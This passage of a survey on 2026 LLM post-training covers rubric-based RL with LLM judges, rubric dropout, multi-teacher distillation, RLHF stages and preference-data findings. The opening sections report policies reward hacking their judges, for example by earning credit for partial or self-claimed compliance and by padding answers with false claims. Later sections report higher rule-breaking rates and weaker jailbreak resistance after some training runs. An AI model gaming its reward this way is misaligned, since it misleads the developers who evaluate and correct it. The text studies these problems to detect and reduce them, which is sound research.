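By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy was mostly learning how to earn undeserved credit. The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug when the rubric also required the dose, gave credit for points the answer only implied, and accepted statements that were on the right topic but did not make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

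A simple equation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to explain why small errors grow. It writes the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias toward features of the answer and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise tends to average out over many updates, but a bias rewards the same feature each time, so the policy learns to produce more of it. Known biases favor long answers, agreement with the user, and answers that claim to meet the criteria. Mehta and Chen told one of their judges that an answer's own claims about meeting a criterion were not evidence.

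Some of these biases come from the judge and others from the form of the rubric. Chen and colleagues report that models favor their own outputs, and that scores can also change with the order of the criteria or the wording of the scoring scale. Rewriting the prompt does little to reduce the judge's own biases, and switching to a different judge model does little to reduce those caused by the rubric's form.

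### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judging helped with the errors in the table but did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the model it started from. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

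Judges also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that a rubric can easily list facts an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

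This is a serious problem for the claim that rubrics avoid the weaknesses of preference training, because training with reward models had already made policies write too much. But the evidence is limited because the reference judges are also language models, and the team ran each setting only once and did not retrain with a more balanced rubric to test its explanation.

Mehta and Chen's results are consistent with that explanation. Their tool-use rubrics listed prohibited actions, and taking one reduced the reward to zero or below. After this training, the model broke a rule on 32.5% of AutomationBench tasks, down from 37.3%. The version trained on document questions also completed more of the office tasks than before, but its rate of rule-breaking rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The training sets differed in many other ways, so the prohibitions may not account for the whole difference.

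Chen and colleagues also cite a theorem that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true reward is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. This rules out a single rubric that works for every purpose, but has little bearing on whether a good rubric can be written for a particular medical question. It is a better argument for writing separate criteria for each task than for giving up rubrics.

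### Repairs and their cost

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The policy can't rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion, because that criterion is sometimes ignored. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

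The team, mostly from Scale AI and several American universities, trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Even if Claude is a stricter grader, a constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall as the other rose.

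| Claude's average score, steps 400–600 | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak to step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout works less well when criteria are similar. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved Claude's scores further.

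Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric's writer never thought of, but other methods change the rubric itself. According to Chen and colleagues, DR Tulu, a system for training research assistants, writes new negative criteria during training when it detects that the policy has found a loophole. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for and repairs defects before reinforcement learning begins, and can be combined with methods such as dropout. When part of the work can be tested, a developer can also combine the rubric with a program that tests that part. Another project in the survey rewards generated code for running correctly as well as for meeting its rubric, so that superficial compliance earns nothing.

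Developers can also stop training before the damage becomes large, but they can't use the training judge's score to decide when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measured the policy itself. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric, but with the weak judge it stopped shrinking midway through training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to choose a checkpoint without running stronger judges.

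A stronger training judge would prevent more of the errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Scoring also takes a lot of computing when the judge writes out its reasoning for every judgment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, built a system that moves chips between writing answers, judging them and updating the policy as the demand for each changes. On a cluster of 128 chips, it processed 1.5 to 2.05 times as much work as systems with a fixed division of chips.

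Even with faster systems, a developer may be unable to afford the best judge for every answer. A reasonable compromise is to train with a cheaper judge and, every few dozen steps, have a stronger one from a different company grade the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. If only the score with the rubric is rising, the rubric needs revision before training continues.

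## Where preference training fits in the recipes of 2026

A single assistant has to learn from several kinds of reward, and training on one kind can undo what the model learned from another. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for following precise instructions could make a model's chat answers worse. In 2026, several developers dealt with these conflicts by training a specialist model for each skill and then teaching one general model to match them all. Developers can use preference training on a specialist, the general model, or both.

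### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

The new method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. It has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a starting model and then train separate copies of it on different skills, usually with reinforcement learning. These copies are the teachers.
2. Another copy, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt.
3. The teacher for that type of prompt reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

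DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT also transferred skills from one model to another, but by training the student to imitate finished solutions. A model trained only on a teacher's text isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on the student's own outputs, including its mistakes.

At each position $t$, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the teacher $\pi_T$,

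$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student chose and gives it the advantage

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

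Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The first token has an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$ and the second $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx +0.59$. Their average is −0.51, the negative of the KL divergence. Once the two models agree, every advantage is zero, so training no longer changes the student.

These advantages work in an ordinary reinforcement learning system, but they carry more information than a single reward for the whole answer. When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Here, the teacher scores each token separately, so the first 300 tokens can score well and the next one badly.

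The direction of the divergence matters too. Suppose the teacher opens half its answers one way and half another, while the student uses the first opening 99% of the time. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's choices, is 0.64. The forward version, which averages over the teacher's, is 1.61. If the student uses the second opening only once in 10,000 answers, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, but the forward one reaches 3.91. Reverse KL therefore adds little penalty when a student settles on one of the teacher's good options. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that combines twelve specialists, presents this as an advantage for transferring skills. It may be less desirable in creative writing, where variety is part of the quality. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with forward KL from four teachers. To save computation,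 the training method compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually and groups the rest together.

### From MiMo-V2-Flash to Nemotron 3 Ultra

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method under this name in January 2026, in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The model has 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for any one token. Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety, then distilled them into one student. The table shows some of the results:

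| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student) | 86.2 |

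The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests Xiaomi reported. It can beat a teacher partly because Xiaomi adds an ordinary outcome reward to the distillation advantage, so a correct answer still earns credit when the teacher would have written something else. The student closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified (5.6 of 6.4 points), but only 32% on BrowseComp.

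On both Arena-Hard tests, the best teacher was the student model itself before distillation, so it had no stronger chat specialist to learn from, and its creative writing got worse. Preferences entered training earlier, when a language model scored answers for helpfulness and safety using detailed rubrics and reference answers. For web development, a vision model also rated recordings of the finished pages on appearance and function. These quality judgments came from AI models, and the report's account of the rewards includes no reward model trained on human comparisons.

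DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation in April 2026 for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models for areas including mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction-following. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist, then trained it using GRPO and reward models designed for that area's measures of success. The specialists served as teachers for the final model, so any preferences in those reward models reach it through them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead of only for the chosen token, which estimates the divergence more exactly but takes more computation. Adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed to score each answer, because only one teacher has to process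 it.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June 2026 and also had more than ten teachers, but Nvidia distilled them in two rounds because some worked better when added after others. According to an Interconnects conversation that month between Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, a colleague from Ai2, Nvidia could not simply merge teachers that had been trained very differently. Nvidia suspected that the teachers had learned different ways of reasoning from different SFT data, so the student's answers were too unlike the teachers' own for their corrections to be reliable. The problem arose because Nvidia was developing the teachers and the student at the same time.

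A controlled test supports this explanation. *MOPD* (2026), a follow-up study of the method, replaced a mathematics teacher of the same origin as the student with a stronger Qwen3 model of different origin. Training became increasingly unstable. One version, which compared only the most likely tokens, collapsed around step 18, and its score on one benchmark ended at 0.9 instead of 51.8. Malik and colleagues had similarly found that the highest-scoring reward models produced weak policies if they came from a different lineage.

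In the training of Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, a frozen copy of the student serves as the teacher for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar behavior (*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, 2026). This safeguard serves much the same purpose as the reference model in RLHF.

### GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1

Other leading developers combine skills without this kind of distillation, or use less of it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines the main alternatives. GLM-5, a Chinese open model from February 2026, goes through SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general tasks, with distillation between stages to preserve earlier skills. For MAI-Thinking-1, released in June, Microsoft trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written solutions, and finished with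 another long run of reinforcement learning. This recipe is closer to DeepSeek-R1's than to V4's. Neither outline includes a separate preference stage, although GLM-5's general stage is a natural place for preference-based rewards.

Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the spread of MOPD. First, reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and agentic tasks together eventually improves one and worsens another. Second, separate teams can build specialists in parallel, which suits a large company. Third, researchers had learned how to make on-policy distillation work. Timbers adds that he has not seen clear evidence of how much better it is than fine-tuning on the specialists' solutions, so Microsoft may have lost little by choosing the simpler method.

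### A teacher trained with RLHF

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is the most direct example of how distillation can pass on human preferences. Nvidia trained this 30-billion-parameter model in stages, with distillation in the middle to repair skills that earlier stages had damaged. Yang and colleagues used three teachers, all trained from the same fine-tuned model. One was good at mathematics, one came from the earlier training on instructions and other checkable tasks, and one had gone through RLHF.

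The RLHF teacher learned from a generative reward model, the kind of judge that Nvidia trained on human ratings for Nemotron 3 Nano. To see how well distillation passed on the result, Yang and colleagues compared it with running RLHF directly from the same starting checkpoint:

| Training | Steps | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
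| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached the same level in creative writing in a third of the steps and did better on hard prompts, perhaps because the student was also learning from the other two teachers. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the RLHF teacher, though. Distillation is an efficient way to combine preference training with other skills, but it still requires a teacher trained on preferences.

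The mathematics behind DPO explains why a student can learn preferences this way without using a reward model. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, so a student that minimizes its reverse KL divergence from $\pi^*$ also maximizes the RLHF objective. A real teacher only approximates $\pi^*$, and the student copies its mistakes. But the student has less opportunity to find new ways to exploit the reward model, because its training signal fades as it approaches the teacher. A developer can also choose a teacher checkpoint from before over-optimization began.

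Nvidia then ran a separate RLHF stage of about 30 steps. The judge compared all 120 pairs among the 16 answers to each prompt, instead of the 16 comparisons used for Nemotron 3 Nano. Nvidia used a KL penalty of 0.03 to protect the model's other abilities, although it had set the penalty to zero in the earlier reinforcement learning stages. The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, which is 2.7 and 7.7 points higher than the distilled model in the table. But Nvidia also trained the model on long documents and code after RLHF, so RLHF may not account for all of the gains.

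When Nvidia's model always reasoned before answering during RLHF, the training had almost no effect on instruction-following. Mixing in answers without reasoning made training converge faster and slightly raised some scores, but it damaged instruction-following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains. Nvidia therefore trained instruction-following first and repaired chat quality in later stages.

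### RLHF at the end of Nemotron 3 Super

Another Nvidia team gave preferences a larger role in Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from March 2026. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning covered 21 environments at once, from mathematics and coding to safety and chat. A generative reward model supplied rewards throughout this stage. Nvidia then trained the model on software engineering and finished with a dedicated RLHF stage.

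Nvidia trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, part of Arena's public votes, and newly collected human preferences. The reward model was also trained to follow written principles, which let the team specify how Nemotron should behave on sensitive subjects such as safety and its own identity.

Timbers said that the RLHF stage produced "pretty massive gains", but their size is hard to judge because Nvidia's account of post-training gives no scores from before and after the stage. The finished model scored 73.9 on Arena-Hard v2, about the same as Qwen3.5-122B at 75.2 and well below OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 90.3. A dedicated RLHF stage therefore did not guarantee the best chat score, though it may still have produced a large gain from a low starting point.

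Nvidia's two teams also disagree about how to avoid conflicts between skills. The Super team found that training on one environment at a time severely hurt performance elsewhere, while training on all of them together was stable. Yang and colleagues reported that training in sequence rarely damaged earlier skills if the order was right, though they still needed distillation to recover some lost performance. The models, data and order of training all differed, so the results don't show which approach is better.

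### Rufus-Air and an open reward model

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a final RLHF stage can add. The team trained the 106-billion-parameter base model of GLM-4.5-Air in eight stages. They generally put rewards that are hard to exploit first and the preference reward last, so that the model had little time to learn to exploit it. DeepSeek had used its preference models only in the last 400 steps of R1's training for the same reason.

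The team paid for no new human labels. Its reward model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which anyone can download. The policy wrote answers to old prompts, the reward model scored them, and GRPO did the rest. The results were:

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
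| IFBench (precise instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

This is a large gain in chat with almost no loss elsewhere. A Claude model, rather than the reward model, judged the Arena-Hard answers. But the team monitored the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, and the result may be slightly too favorable if those scores influenced which checkpoint it released. Creative writing remained a weakness. In the same tests, the official version of GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.3 and Nemotron 3 Super scored 61.5.

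The choice of prompts mattered a great deal, even though the team didn't train on their human labels. It first used all the prompts in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 assistants, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. For the final run, the team dropped examples with empty or otherwise defective answers, which left 75,815 of the 112,052 prompts.

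HelpSteer3 worked less well, despite its more varied tasks. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined, and Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score such complicated requests. They also left out agentic tasks and prompts with many constraints. Nvidia had used HelpSteer3 successfully with a much larger judge that reasons before scoring, so the poor results probably came from pairing these prompts with this reward model rather than from the dataset alone.

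To keep answers short, the team lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive. This cutoff is arbitrary because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If two equally long answers score 2 and −1, the rule penalizes only the first. Adding 3 to every score for that prompt would leave the reward model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the rule would then penalize both answers. The reward model gave even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.2. The policy's answers were probably better than those, but on prompts where they also scored below zero, the rule did nothing to discourage padding.

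### Why DPO left most leading recipes

Lambert and Timbers discussed these changes in June 2026, before Rufus-Air came out. Lambert said that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers said that most developers who dropped DPO after DeepSeek-R1 now use preferences as one of the rewards in the reinforcement learning stage. Amazon's team explicitly chose this approach so that the reward would apply to the policy's own new answers.

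Lambert's explanation is that developers need DPO less when the rest of their training is better matched to the model. A small team often fine-tunes on text written by someone else's stronger model, which may be very different from what its own model would write. DPO can then fix minor flaws caused by this mismatch. A company that generates its SFT data with models closely related to the one it is training starts with fewer of these flaws.

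Timbers was less sure that the change had a purely technical cause, and suspected that fashion played a part alongside careful experiments. He cited the RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super as a sign that developers may be undervaluing preference training. The results from Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Rufus-Air strengthen his point about preference training but provide little evidence about DPO, because both models, like Nemotron 3 Super, used reinforcement learning. A fair test of DPO would add a DPO stage to a recipe with well-matched SFT data and compare it with a short RLHF stage trained on the same preferences.

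Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, kept DPO. Its reasoning and instruction-following versions both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in the same order as Tülu 3. Much of the SFT data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Lambert expects DPO to help in such cases. Ai2 made the preference pairs without human raters, by pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treating the larger model's answer as better.

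Both men worked on Olmo 3, so they have reason to defend its recipe, but they were open about its limits. Lambert said Ai2 had added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around large-scale reinforcement learning, partly because the organization could not manage anything more complicated. He thought the newer recipes had more room for improvement. He still considered DPO a sensible way for a new team with little computing power to make progress, even if others look down on it.

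### Computing shares and what the closed developers disclose

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert (2026) showed these figures in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. They are outside estimates, and the figures for the later quarters are projections.

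Much of the computing goes to agents that work for a long time before they earn a reward, so the increase does not mean that preference training grew at the same rate. In one day of a production run at Microsoft, the median attempt took 93 minutes for software engineering but 2 minutes for instruction-following. The final RLHF runs for Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Rufus-Air took only about 30 steps each. Even a stage that uses a small share of the computing can have a large effect on how a model talks to people.

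Outsiders know much less about preference training at the largest closed developers. OpenAI gave its most specific account in May 2025, when it explained the GPT-4o failure and named user approval as one of several rewards. Lambert mentioned in his talk that the latest GPT models also use MOPD, but that doesn't reveal whether any of their teachers learned from human comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper described using human comparisons for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness, but it dates from 2022. Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels in 2023, but their study doesn't show what Google chose for Gemini. Lambert guesses that human preference data still plays some part in leading models and that synthetic data plays a much bigger one.

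## What preference data teaches: findings from 2023 to 2026

A final RLHF stage made Amazon's Rufus-Air much better at chat, but a higher chat score doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned a style that people like, become better at the tasks themselves, or picked up quirks of how people collected the comparisons, such as the wording of the instructions. Researchers have found evidence for all three.

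### The style hypothesis

In May 2023, a team led by Meta published *LIMA*, which describes a 65-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training. People often liked its answers as much as those of assistants with far more training. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

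*LIMA* used only SFT, so it is indirect evidence about preference data. Its result also depends heavily on how the model is tested. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. One of the two papers that Raghavendra summarizes in *Disentangling Post training performance from data* tested *LIMA*'s hypothesis and found that a handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to teach style, while reasoning performance kept improving with more.

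Raters might reward little besides style, even if post-training can teach more. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) by comparing people's overall scores with their judgments of specific faults. People gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall scores, and they noticed fewer of these errors when an answer sounded assertive.

### Readable features of preference data

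In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the data to find which qualities to examine, whereas Hosking and his colleagues had to choose them in advance. For each pair of answers, they computed embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words after reading pairs in which it was strong.

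To find out which features raters liked, the team fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it appears in longer answers. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
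|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data (HH-RLHF) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data (HH-RLHF) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
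| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Across the study's seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Much of what a reward model learns from these conversations can therefore be described in a few plain phrases, only some of which are about style. The two features people liked most consistently were structured formatting and direct, relevant answers. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, while giving a direct, relevant answer raised it by 36.

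The study can't show how much raters care about correctness. The team removed prompts with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, kept such prompts. They showed GPT-4o 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena and asked it why the voter might have preferred the winner. It gave 4,469 different reasons, which the team grouped into categories. Clarity was a reason in 48% of pairs, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

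The 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons. The paper presents this as covering most of the variation in preferences between people, but the 89% is a share of GPT-4o's descriptions and doesn't measure how individual voters differ. GPT-4o also knew which answer had won, so it could always find a plausible explanation. When 50 people looked at some of the pairs, they chose GPT-4o's specific reason from a list more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing at other people's motives. The results make it unlikely that voters care only about style, though some of the preferences labeled "clarity" could be preferences for headings and bullet points.

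### Why datasets differ

A preference dataset can only teach preferences about things that differ between the answers. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked raters to start a conversation about values, using the same instruction. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which differed mainly in tone and in whether they would discuss the topic at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, so its raters chose between different recommendations in a similar style.

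Raters' preferences also differ between settings. A flippant joke raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena voters showed no clear preference for polite or less harmful answers, unlike raters in the two other datasets it examined. When developers combine such datasets, as they often do, the reward model learns an unplanned mixture of these preferences.

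The labels may also reflect a coincidence. Community Alignment's raters disliked answers that emphasized sustainability, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question, so raters may have disliked the irrelevance rather than the subject. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability, even when users ask about it.

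A developer who finds such a feature can correct the labels responsible for it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, and it was right on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They reversed up to 1,000 votes in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. This raised safety accuracy to 46.2% and did not significantly change accuracy in the other domains.

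### Learning from two weak answers

Preference pairs can also improve a model's skill even when both answers are worse than what the model can already write. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, which solved 76.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They collected answers to a large set of general prompts from two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 to imitate the 1-billion-parameter model's answers lowered its score to 46.4%, and imitating the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered it to 70.3%. Using DPO instead to train Tülu 3 to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers over the 1-billion-parameter model's raised its score to 81.5%.

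Imitation pulls a model toward the chosen answer, even if that answer is worse than the model's own. DPO moves the model in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and the model can continue past the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta.

They demonstrated this by counting the bold sections in a model's answers. Before training, a Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three sections lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that ranked three sections above two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in bold. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The experiment also shows how a slight preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers could produce a model that overdoes both.

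The team then built full preference datasets from weak models and compared them with Tülu 3's original pairs, which came from much stronger models with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Chosen over rejected answers | GSM8K: model that wrote the chosen answers | GSM8K: trained model | MATH: model that wrote the chosen answers | MATH: trained model | Trained model's average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
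| No preference training | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset performed as well as the original, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels alone. But all three models that wrote the chosen answers were better at MATH than Tülu 3, the model being trained, so the MATH gains could come partly from learning a stronger model's methods. On GSM8K, the Llama model scored only 0.3 points below Tülu 3. The clearest evidence that a weaker model's answers can help comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored almost 10 points below Tülu 3 on GSM8K but helped raise Tülu 3's score by 3.8 points.

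The results are consistent with the idea that abilities come from pretraining. In some of the pairs, the larger model wrote out its reasoning while the smaller one gave only an answer. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it makes a model more likely to solve problems already within its ability. Gains in factual knowledge were much smaller. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the best weak dataset raised the score from 29.6 to 31.7.

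The team labeled the larger model's answer in each of these pairs as better, without using a human or AI judge. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from the contrast between two answers, but not how much of that contrast human raters notice and reward.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a much simpler setting. The model is a vector that classifies inputs as positive or negative, and $\theta^*$ is the vector that always classifies them correctly. If a model's vector has a cosine similarity of $\alpha$ with $\theta^*$, its accuracy is

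$$1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}.$$

Suppose the student has a similarity of 0.6 and is right 70.5% of the time, while two teachers have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 and are right about 60% and 53% of the time. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's. The part of this difference that points toward $\theta^*$ is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

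The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors, so they do little damage at first. In this example, the student's accuracy peaks at about 70.8%. About twice the training needed to reach that peak returns accuracy to its starting level, and more training lowers it further. The theory explains how learning from weak teachers is possible, but not why the gains with language models are so much larger.

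### When the contrast teaches the wrong thing

A larger gap between the two answers generally helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But Tülu 3 got worse when Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both answers were much better than Tülu 3's own, and DPO made both less likely, so the team suspects that DPO was training the model away from good behavior.

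*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) attributes such declines to a "squeezing effect". When DPO lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely, which may not be the chosen answer.

A larger model's answers can also be worse in some respects. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to trick into giving harmful answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training Tülu 3 on pairs that favored the larger model's answers lowered its average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training it on its original pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

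Ai2 later used the method in Olmo 3. In their talk *Research in the Wild* (2026), Geng and Lambert described problems that the original experiments had not prepared them for, such as answers that gave the model's name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also found that the better of two SFT models could end up much worse than the other after DPO. The value of a preference dataset therefore depends on the model it trains, and comparing SFT models before the preference stage can lead a developer to pick the wrong one.

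### Models that still rank pairs wrongly

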